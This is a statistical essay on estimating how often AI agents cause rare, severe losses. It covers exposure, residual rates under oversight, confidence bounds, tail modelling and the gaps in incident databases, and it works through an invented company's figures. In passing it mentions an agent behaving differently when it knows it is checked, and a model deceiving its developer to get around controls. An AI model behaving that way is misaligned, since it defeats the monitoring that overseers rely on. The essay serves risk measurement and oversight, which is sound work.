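# Estimating where rare, severe failures are likely in AI deployments

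## What is estimated, and from what data

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, changing records or paying invoices. When an organisation runs agents on tens of thousands of tasks a day, nearly all of the tasks end well or cause only small losses, but a very few could cause a large one. People cannot check every task, so the organisation has to estimate where large losses are most likely to get past its existing checks and assign its reviewers there.

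Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents' actions are overseen and how often they are irreversible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from its customers' agents and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents with some visible safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. These figures are uncertain because a model did the classifying and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations. People were involved in 67% of tool calls on highly complex tasks, against 87% on the simplest. Anthropic thinks part of the likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Public supervisors may face a similar problem. *Supervision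 policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that reports of AI risks and incidents will exceed what supervisors can handle.

### Terms

A severe failure is an AI action whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, whether or not the system made an error. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation framework that has not yet been validated empirically, separates harm from a malfunction, harm from a system that behaves exactly as intended, and harm from misuse. For example, if an agent built to pay invoices pays a forged one, the payment is a severe failure if the loss exceeds the threshold, even though the agent did what it was built to do.

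A threshold in dollars is convenient, but it leaves out harms with no agreed price, such as a breach of privacy. For these, Srivastava suggests estimating the probability that the harm reaches a stated level, without putting a price on it.

Oversight means the checks applied to an AI system, such as human approval, automated monitoring and later review. Exposure is the number of tasks, hours or miles in which a failure could have occurred. A count of failures means little without exposure, because two failures in 500 tasks is a rate 10,000 times higher than two in five million.

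An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have become a severe failure, but a check stopped it or it happened to do little damage. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, draws a similar distinction in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* between actual harms ("AI incidents") and potential dangers ("AI hazards"). A hazard is broader than a near miss, however, because it doesn't require an event. According to techUK, a British trade association, the OECD's definition of a serious hazard includes even a circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. An agent with needlessly broad permissions would fit that description before it had done anything.

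A task summary is a short description of what someone asked an AI system to do and which tools and permissions it had. It does not include the full record of the run. An example is "Refund a duplicate charge; may read orders and issue refunds up to $500." A task class is a group of tasks with similar summaries that are treated together in an estimate.

### An invented deployment

The following deployment and all its figures are invented. A company's agents do 1,000,000 tasks a month, in four classes. The company counts any loss above $100,000 as a severe failure, and it has had four such failures in twelve months.

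| Task class | Tasks a month | Tasks in twelve months | Severe failures in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read-only lookups | 700,000 | 8,400,000 | 0 |
| B: code changes in test environments | 250,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |
| C: outbound messages and record changes | 45,000 | 540,000 | 2 |
| D: payments and changes to live infrastructure | 5,000 | 60,000 | 1 |

The rate is one severe failure in 3,000,000 tasks for class B, one in 270,000 for class C and one in 60,000 for class D. Because the counts are so small, any of these rates could be much too high or much too low.

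The company's review budget, the number of tasks its people can review in a period, is 2,000 a month, or one task in 500. If reviewers chose tasks at random and there were four severe failures a year, they would come across one about every 125 years. The same 2,000 reviews would cover two-fifths of class D. Random checking is still good for other purposes, but it is nearly useless for finding severe failures here, and any better plan needs some estimate of where they occur.

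### The basic quantity

Most definitions of risk combine how likely a harm is with how large it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many safety standards build on, and from Kaplan and Garrick's older formulation, which defines risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The paper also notes that a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities is an input to a risk calculation, not its result, because the score isn't in units of harm or likelihood.

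For a task class over a given period, the calculation is:

expected harm = exposure × residual rate × mean severity

The residual rate is the number of severe failures per task that occur despite current oversight. Mean severity is the average loss in those failures. An average over everything the agents attempted would be too high if, for example, approvers blocked the huge payments but let medium-sized ones through.

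Suppose that a severe failure costs $300,000 on average in both class C and class D. This figure is only for illustration, because the company's four losses are too few to establish one. The expected harm in class D is then 5,000 × 1/60,000 × $300,000, or $25,000 a month. In class C it is 45,000 × 1/270,000 × $300,000, or $50,000 a month. Class C has twice the expected harm despite its lower failure rate because it has nine times as many tasks. The two totals would be equal if the mean severity in class D were twice as high. Per task, expected harm is higher in class D, at $5.00 compared with about $1.11 in class C. Someone deciding which class most needs better permissions would compare the totals, while someone deciding where to use one more review would compare the figures per task.

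Srivastava writes expected harm per unit of exposure as the product of three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm after the controls have acted, and the mean severity of that harm. This is an identity that follows from the rules of probability, but using it to predict harm requires a value for each factor, and each value needs its own evidence.

Expected harm also does not predict any particular loss. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) apply an earlier version of the identity to Knight Capital, a trading firm that released faulty software in 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff stopped the trading. They treat that loss as the expected loss, assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm, and infer a 98% probability of failure per software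 release. This inference is invalid because a loss that has happened is one draw from a distribution. A firm with a 1% chance of failure per release could have suffered the same loss.

### Raw and residual rates

The raw rate is the number of severe failures per task that would occur if no oversight stopped them. It connects to the residual rate as follows:

residual rate = raw rate × (1 − share of failures that oversight stops)

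Class D had one severe failure in 60,000 tasks. If the checks on payments stop half of all would-be severe failures, the agents attempted about two in the year. If the checks stop 95%, the agents attempted about twenty, and nineteen became near misses. If the checks stop 99%, the agents attempted about a hundred. The incident history is the same in all three cases, so we could distinguish them only from a record of near misses, if anyone kept one.

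For this reason, one cannot directly compare an incident history with a test that runs without safeguards. Suppose a test team gives agents realistic class D work in a sandbox, with no approvals and no monitor, and finds one severe failure in 3,000 tasks. That is twenty times the rate in the company's own history, but the two results are consistent if oversight stops 95% of severe failures. If a manager took the good history as proof that the agents are safe and dropped the approval step to save time, severe failures might rise from one a year to twenty. Smaller changes in oversight matter too. If approvers get tired and the share of severe failures stopped falls from 95% to 90%, the rate of those that get through doubles, even though the agents haven't changed.

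Writers use the term "residual risk" for different things. In the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, it is the risk left after treatment, as *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) explains. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's safety framework likewise calls for an assessment of residual risk for each deployment, taking its safeguards into account, according to the quotations in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test suite for business agents, residual risk is the fraction of risky runs in which a safeguard fails to stop or correct the forbidden final action. This fraction corresponds to the factor in brackets in the formula above, so a residual risk of 5% in this sense is compatible with any raw rate.

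The share stopped is usually the least certain number in the formula. One way to measure it is to run the same dangerous cases with a check switched off and then on. Srivastava gives a hypothetical result of harm in 12 of 40 cases without the check and in 1 of 80 with it. Taken at face value, these results mean the check lets through about 4% of the harm, but a cautious allowance for the small samples raises that to 41%. Checks may also fail together. If one misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, both miss 2% only if their misses are independent. When nobody knows how they depend on each other, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 10%, and the upper end is quite plausible for, say, two monitors with the same underlying model.

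Oversight can also change the raw rate. Srivastava and Sah assume that the probability of failure does not depend on how much automation there is, an assumption that Srivastava's later version drops. People may hand over riskier jobs once they know that an approver will check the agent's work. The agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being checked. The guarantees of *agent-risk* (2026), a method for judging changes to agents from their logs, do not cover that case. A raw rate from a test without safeguards is therefore a reasonable starting point for the formula, but the rate may change once safeguards are added.

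### How often, how bad, and where

People discussing AI risk tend to mix up how often failures occur, how large the worst possible loss is, and where failures occur, but these questions need different data.

Frequency is a rate over a stated mix of tasks. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines it formally as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where x is a task drawn from a distribution D, M(x) is the action that the model M proposes, and C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic action. The rate depends on both the model and the mix of tasks, so it changes when the work changes. It can be above zero even if nobody has ever found a task that triggers the failure, because a search can miss rare cases.

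How bad the worst loss will be depends on the tail of the distribution of outcomes, where events are rare and very harmful. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can hardly attack many people at once, so the total harm from shark attacks is the sum of many similar events. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the forest lost, and a guess about the size of the next one can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Harm from agents that can repeat an action thousands of times before anyone notices looks more like harm from fires. We could learn little from four losses just above $100,000 about whether a loss of $50 million is possible. Srivastava therefore asks for the average to be accompanied by a stress scenario, which is a severe but plausible event with its assumptions written out and no probability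 attached.

The invented company's recorded failures came from classes B, C and D. The zero for class A does not establish that read-only lookups are safe, though they may well be. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm with no recorded cases as "absence of evidence", because the record depends on detection and reporting as well as on what happened. Even a perfectly accurate failure rate for class D would not show which of next month's 5,000 payments and infrastructure changes deserves a second look.

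### Four kinds of evidence

Only incident records document harm that actually occurred, with real money at stake and the real checks in place, so they are evidence about the residual rate. The invented company knows its exposure exactly, but public incident collections mostly lack this information. Abraham and colleagues warn that these collections' counts mix the true rate with how much the systems are used and how often people report incidents.

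Task summaries can be written for every task before it runs, including kinds of task that have no history, so they can help predict where failures will occur. They contain no failures themselves.

When the model changes, the old record becomes a less reliable guide to future failures. The operator can then run a deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through the new model to predict how often it will misbehave after release. The mix of requests is realistic, but the new model's actions have no real consequences, so someone still has to judge what the loss would have been.

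Controlled tests can reveal failures too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary work. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* explains that an evaluation may cover thousands of cases while a model in use handles billions of queries a day. At that volume, Angell, Singhal and colleagues expect even rare worst-case behaviours to occur (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Testers can concentrate on dangerous cases and switch the safeguards off, which gives a raw failure rate for their own mix of cases. Comparing that rate with class D's one failure in 60,000 tasks requires two conversions, one for how often such cases arise in real work and one for the share of failures that oversight stops.

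## Why a few failures support only wide estimates

Class D's rate of one severe failure in 60,000 tasks rests on a single event. With the same agents, the recorded rate would have been zero if that payment had gone out a day after the year closed, and it would have doubled if the approvers had missed one more. Statistical theory gives the range of true rates that could reasonably have produced a given count, and the range is very wide for counts this small. The size of the losses is even harder to estimate.

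### What zero failures can establish

Class A had no severe failures in 8.4 million tasks. Let p be the true probability that one of these tasks ends in a severe failure, and assume that p is the same for every task and that the tasks are independent. The chance that n tasks all pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

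(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For class A the bound is 3/8,400,000, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is three severe failures a year at the class's present volume. A year with no severe failures in class A is therefore just about compatible with a true average of three a year, even though the whole company recorded only four. The true rate may well be a thousand times lower, but the company can't establish that from the record alone.

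Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the same reasoning to predict future failures. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. When t equals t₀, this is one half, so the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one severe failure in class A's next 8.4 million tasks. This is probably too pessimistic for read-only lookups, but that judgment rests on prior knowledge about read-only tools, which is not part of the count.

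### Intervals for one or two failures

When failures are rare and independent, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. If k failures are observed, the lower end of an exact 95% interval for μ is the value that gives k or more failures a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the value that gives k or fewer a 2.5% chance. The interval is 0.025 to 5.57 for one observed failure and 0.24 to 7.22 for two. Dividing both ends by the number of tasks gives an interval for the failure rate per task.

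| Task class | Severe failures | Tasks | Observed rate | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8,400,000 | 0 | below 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 1 | 3,000,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 2 | 540,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D | 1 | 60,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The upper end of class D's interval is about 220 times the lower end. With ten failures the ratio would be about four, and with a hundred it would be 1.5.

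The observed rate in class D is 4.5 times that in class C, but their intervals overlap almost entirely. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. Classes C and D had three severe failures between them, and class D had a tenth of their combined tasks. If the two rates were the same, the chance of at least one of the three failures occurring in class D would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, which is far too high for the result to count as evidence of a difference.

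The same uncertainty applies to expected harm. At $300,000 a failure, the best estimates were $50,000 a month for class C and $25,000 for class D. With these intervals, class C could range from about $6,000 to $181,000 and class D from about $600 to $139,000, before allowing for any doubt about the $300,000. These ranges overlap so much that a manager could not reliably rank the two classes by expected harm.

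A few failures can still show that classes differ if the difference is big enough. Class A has 70% of the company's tasks, so if every class had the same failure rate, the chance of all four failures falling outside class A would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. The company therefore has decent grounds to think class A is safer than the average of the others, though somebody who noticed the pattern before testing it should discount the result a little.

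### How much testing a low rate requires

By the rule of three, demonstrating that class D's rate is below 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, would take 3 million tasks without a severe failure. Class D has 60,000 tasks a year, so this would take 50 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks, or 79 years. Even a system whose true rate was half the target would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million tasks without a severe failure.

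Engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission would need an expected 10¹⁰ hours of testing to fail once. That is 1.14 million years on one unit or 114 years on 10,000 units, and they add that budgets rarely allow for more than ten units.

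Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen steeply during debugging. One program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed bugs. To reach the target, they would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers find the frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

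Littlewood and Strigini report that redundancy reduced failures in experiments much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for another. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 10,000, independence would imply that both fail together on one in 100 million. Measuring how often they actually fail together would require the same impractical amount of testing.

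In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They compared the cars with US drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the answers below are at 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
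|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The second row is based on the number of failures needed to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ, which is about (1.96/δ)², or 96 when δ is 0.2. The invented company would take 24 years to have 96 severe failures across all its classes.

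Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has since driven nearly the minimum distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company puts its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets, or 55 fewer crashes overall. These figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The exact upper limit for a count of three is about 8.8, still far below 58, so the uncertainty in the count doesn't change the conclusion. The conclusion does depend on Waymo's own reconstruction of how often human drivers would have crashed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, found a smaller difference for crashes of all kinds in about 50 million miles, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human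 drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Deaths are rarer, and according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Small subsets of the data also contain too few crashes for a precise estimate. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it lists on its website as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

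In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one engineer objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The engineer's group redid the analysis with that confidence included and found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the result depended heavily on the initial level of confidence.

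Unlike tests of cars and aircraft, tests of AI agents can run much faster than real work. If a class D task takes ten minutes in a sandbox, 1,000 copies running in parallel could finish 3 million tasks in three weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that a system with few inputs could be tested to very low failure rates if each test were quick enough, but they warned that somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make a similar point about simulation. Once the number of tests is no longer the limit, the main doubts are whether the test environment is realistic and whether the judge can be trusted. If an automated judge misses half of all severe failures, 3 million apparently clean tasks support a bound of only 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the target.

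Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Their earlier paper describes another option, designing the wider system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. The company might have its bank enforce a daily cap on the agents' payments. At least for payments, that could help more with class D than decades of counting would.

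### How large the next loss could be

Suppose the company pools its four severe losses with 16 from similar firms, which gives it 20 losses above $100,000. It wants to know how likely such a loss is to exceed $10 million, although none of the 20 came close.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such questions. Its peaks-over-threshold method ignores ordinary outcomes and models only the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold. In the 1970s Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that, for nearly all the distributions used in practice, these excesses approach the same family of curves as the threshold rises. The family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

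P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

X is the loss, u is the threshold and y is the excess over it. The scale σ, in dollars, sets the typical size of an excess. The tail index ξ sets how slowly the probability of larger losses falls. If ξ is below zero, losses have a maximum, at u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the probability of very large losses quickly becomes negligible (Anthropic's forecasts of rare model behaviours are based on the related Gumbel distribution). If ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy. Far out in the tail, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare when ξ = 0.5 but only ten times as rare when ξ = 1. In the AI Safety Book's example, forest fires would have a ξ well above zero and shark attacks would not.

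To apply the method, the analyst picks a threshold, counts how often losses exceed it, and fits σ and ξ to the excesses. The frequency of losses above some larger amount x is then

frequency above x = frequency above u × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

In the example, u and σ are both $100,000 and x is $10 million, so (x − u)/σ is 99. With ξ = 0.5, the chance that a severe loss exceeds $10 million is (1 + 49.5)⁻², or about 0.0004. With ξ = 1, it is 1/100, or 0.01. At four severe failures a year, the company should expect a loss above $10 million about once in 640 years if ξ is 0.5 and once in 25 years if ξ is 1.

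An analyst cannot distinguish these two cases from twenty losses. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses, so for ξ = 0.5 and n = 20 it is about 0.34. Lowering ξ by one standard error reduces the chance of exceeding $10 million from 0.0004 to about 0.00000002, and raising it by one standard error increases the chance to 0.005. A 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.16 to 1.16. At the lower end, no loss could exceed $725,000, so a $10 million loss is impossible, and at the upper end the chance is 1.7%. These figures hold σ fixed at $100,000, but in practice the analyst has to estimate σ from the same 20 losses, and the standard error formula is only approximate for so small a sample.

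The lack of a $10 million loss among the 20 is little reassurance, because if ξ were 1, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The company would need about 225 severe losses to bring the standard error down to 0.1, which would take 56 years at its current rate.

The uncertainty in ξ also affects the average severe loss, which is u + σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. With ξ = 0.5 the average is $300,000, the figure used for expected harm above, but with ξ = 0.84, one standard error higher, it is $725,000. At ξ = 1 the average is infinite. No company can lose an infinite amount, so in that case the average depends on the largest possible loss. It is about $560,000 if no loss can exceed $10 million and about $1 million if the limit is $1 billion. Capping the worst loss in that case lowers the average as well as ruling out a disaster.

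### Dependence and change

All these calculations assume that failures are independent and that conditions stay the same. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, and when they don't hold, the estimates are usually less certain than they look.

One bad instruction or faulty tool can cause many failures at once. If both of class C's failures came from the same broken message template, the company has seen only one independent event. Even if every such event produced exactly two losses, the upper end of the interval for class C's rate would be 220 times the lower end, rather than about 30 times. A clean record can also contain fewer independent trials than it appears to. Class A's 8.4 million lookups may have consisted of only 10,000 different requests, each repeated 840 times with the same result. The record would then be good evidence about those requests, but for a new kind of request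 the rule of three should use n = 10,000, which gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The 20 pooled losses may also be less independent than they look if the firms use the same underlying model.

If the company replaces its model every four months, each version handles only 20,000 class D tasks. Even with no failures, the bound for that version would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the upper end of the interval from the whole year. Carrying the old record over to a new model assumes that the two fail at similar rates. Littlewood and Strigini raise this concern even about small fixes to ordinary software, since a bad fix can do any amount of damage, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except a long run without failures. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which the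 failure rate can change over time. This is more realistic, but the analyst has more to estimate from the same few failures.

The company counts only failures that got past its checks, so its counts also depend on oversight staying the same. Suppose the checks on class D stopped 95% of severe failures for six months, then 85% after the approvers took on more work. The rate for the year would be about two-thirds of the current rate, and the interval around it would not reflect the difference. The tasks can also change over time. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Bishop worked out from the RAND report that 100 cars could convincingly match the human crash rate in a year, and Thomas replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers.

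### Near misses and continuous scores

One response is to count milder failures, which happen more often. Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags can still stop a crash from becoming fatal. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, this cuts the minimum test from 275 million miles to 1.6 million. Similarly, after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo could report statistically significant reductions in two kinds of milder event, injury crashes and airbag deployments. A typical driver would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance.

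The invented company could do the same with near misses. If it had recorded 19 near misses in class D alongside the one severe failure, the 20 attempts in 60,000 tasks would give a raw rate with a 95% interval of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, much narrower than before. But to get from the raw rate to the residual rate, the company needs the share of attempts that slip through, and one failure out of 20 attempts gives a poor estimate of that share.

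It could measure that share separately by planting fake dangerous cases among the real ones. If 20 of 400 planted cases got past the checks, the share would be about 5%, and multiplying it by the raw rate would give a residual rate of roughly 0.9 to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The top of the interval would then be less than four times the bottom, down from 220 times. This improvement depends entirely on the planted cases being about as hard to catch as real ones.

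Predicting severe events from mild ones relies on a similar assumption, that the ratio between them is stable. The ratio differed for Waymo, whose injury crashes were 82% below the human benchmark and whose serious crashes were 95% below. An analyst who had applied the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes would have predicted more than three times as many serious crashes as occurred. The same method would underestimate the danger from an agent that makes fewer small mistakes but more very large ones than a person.

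Continuous measurements can also help. Zheng and colleagues note that reducing a gradual measure to pass or fail discards information. A company that counts only losses above $100,000 treats a loss of $95,000 like a loss of $5. If it recorded the size of every loss and 200 were above $10,000, it could fit the generalised Pareto distribution to those 200, and the standard error of ξ would fall from 0.34 to about 0.11. A monitor that gives each action a danger score can help in the same way, as long as high scores come before severe failures.

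Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt that small and large losses always have the same causes. A bridge under increasing load usually shows signs of strain before it breaks, but software can work perfectly on one input and fail completely on a very similar one. Its failures tend to come from specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress. A statistical fit to the small losses won't show whether the large ones have different causes. A company with 200 refund errors of around $20,000 each would know a lot about refund errors, but possibly nothing about the chance that an agent deletes a live database.

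## What incident records show and omit

AI agents at other organisations have deleted live databases, and public collections of AI incidents describe some of these cases. But whether a collection includes a case depends on what its editors count as an incident, who hears about the case and whether they report it.

### Public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 1,505 entries in June 2026. Volunteers build it mainly from news reports, anyone can submit an incident, and a leaderboard encourages submissions. An entry needs only an allegation that an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its cases from news media, and the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a third collection, AIAAIC, includes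 potential harm but defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". That definition excludes any loss that a company keeps private, however large.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incident reports from the AIID and rates their severity. An increase in some kind of incident that appears in both is therefore only one piece of evidence.

Even collections that search separately overlap less than one might expect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in their titles and found only six in both. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 such incidents. The two collections together had 30. This estimate assumes that each collection finds incidents independently. Since both depend on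 the press, the true number is probably higher, although differences in how editors word their titles could make it lower. The estimate also excludes incidents that no outsider heard about.

The collections also have no agreed way to count repeated failures. If the same faulty agent overpays suppliers at 50 firms, an editor could record one incident or 50. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

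### Reporting duties

Laws use narrower definitions and set deadlines. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" but not near misses. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and the rest within 15 days. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), so Article 73 will probably produce few reports in 2026.

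California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Such deception counts even if it causes no harm, so the definition includes at least one kind of near miss. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but takes effect only in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*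 (2026).

SB 53 would not require a report of any of the invented company's four losses, because the company uses models but doesn't develop them, and it lost money without anyone being hurt. The new reporting duties should improve the record of the worst events at a few developers, but they will do little to help a business estimate how often agents lose more than $100,000.

### Developers' internal records

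The companies that build and run AI systems have much better data than the public has. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring: filters and fast classifiers screen a system's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic log reviews look for patterns that both missed. With these logs, a company can count its near misses and total tasks, and look up which permissions an agent had when something went wrong.

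Internal records have gaps too. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, so a count of automated alerts would have missed those incidents. Failures that neither people nor monitors noticed are not recorded at all. The evidence may also be split between organisations. For example, a model's developer may see the instruction to pay an invoice without learning that the invoice was forged, while the customer sees that money is missing but not what happened inside the model. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this.

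### A test against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, with penalties for not complying. Abraham and colleagues found no other AI application with both a mandatory record of events and a measure of exposure. They used the California data to check how well the AIID follows what happens on the roads.

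The AIID had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, while companies had sent the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) 793 collision reports. From January 2019, when both series have data, the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV series reached 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to only 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

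Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months of each series into six phases adapted from epidemiology, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", using the level and trend of the counts. The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's κ measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

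κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

So someone with only the AIID could hardly do better than guess which phase the collision reports would show.

This test was harder on the AIID than it looks. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that Abraham and colleagues count (their dates span 74), which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series had at least one collision every month, so it never entered that phase and those 46 months could not match. In the remaining 39, the phases matched about a third of the time. If the DMV phases were distributed in those months as they were overall, κ would be about 0.15, still poor. The AIID's 75 incidents also include cars outside California and Teslas under human supervision, so the two series partly count different things. The AIID is still a poor measure of how often these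 cars crash, but a κ of 0.062 shouldn't be read as a measure of press bias alone.

The clearest example of that bias comes from Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record then fell to almost none, from six to eight a month. In the AIID, vehicle incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in press coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but a regulator who looked only at the AIID would have seen no sign that the suspension had worked.

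Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the individual reports. By tracking which companies appeared in reports from California and when, they identified Waymo's arrival, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They conclude that experts can extract information from the AIID that statistical methods miss. They may well be right, but they already knew the industry's history, so a fairer test would use experts who didn't know how things had turned out.

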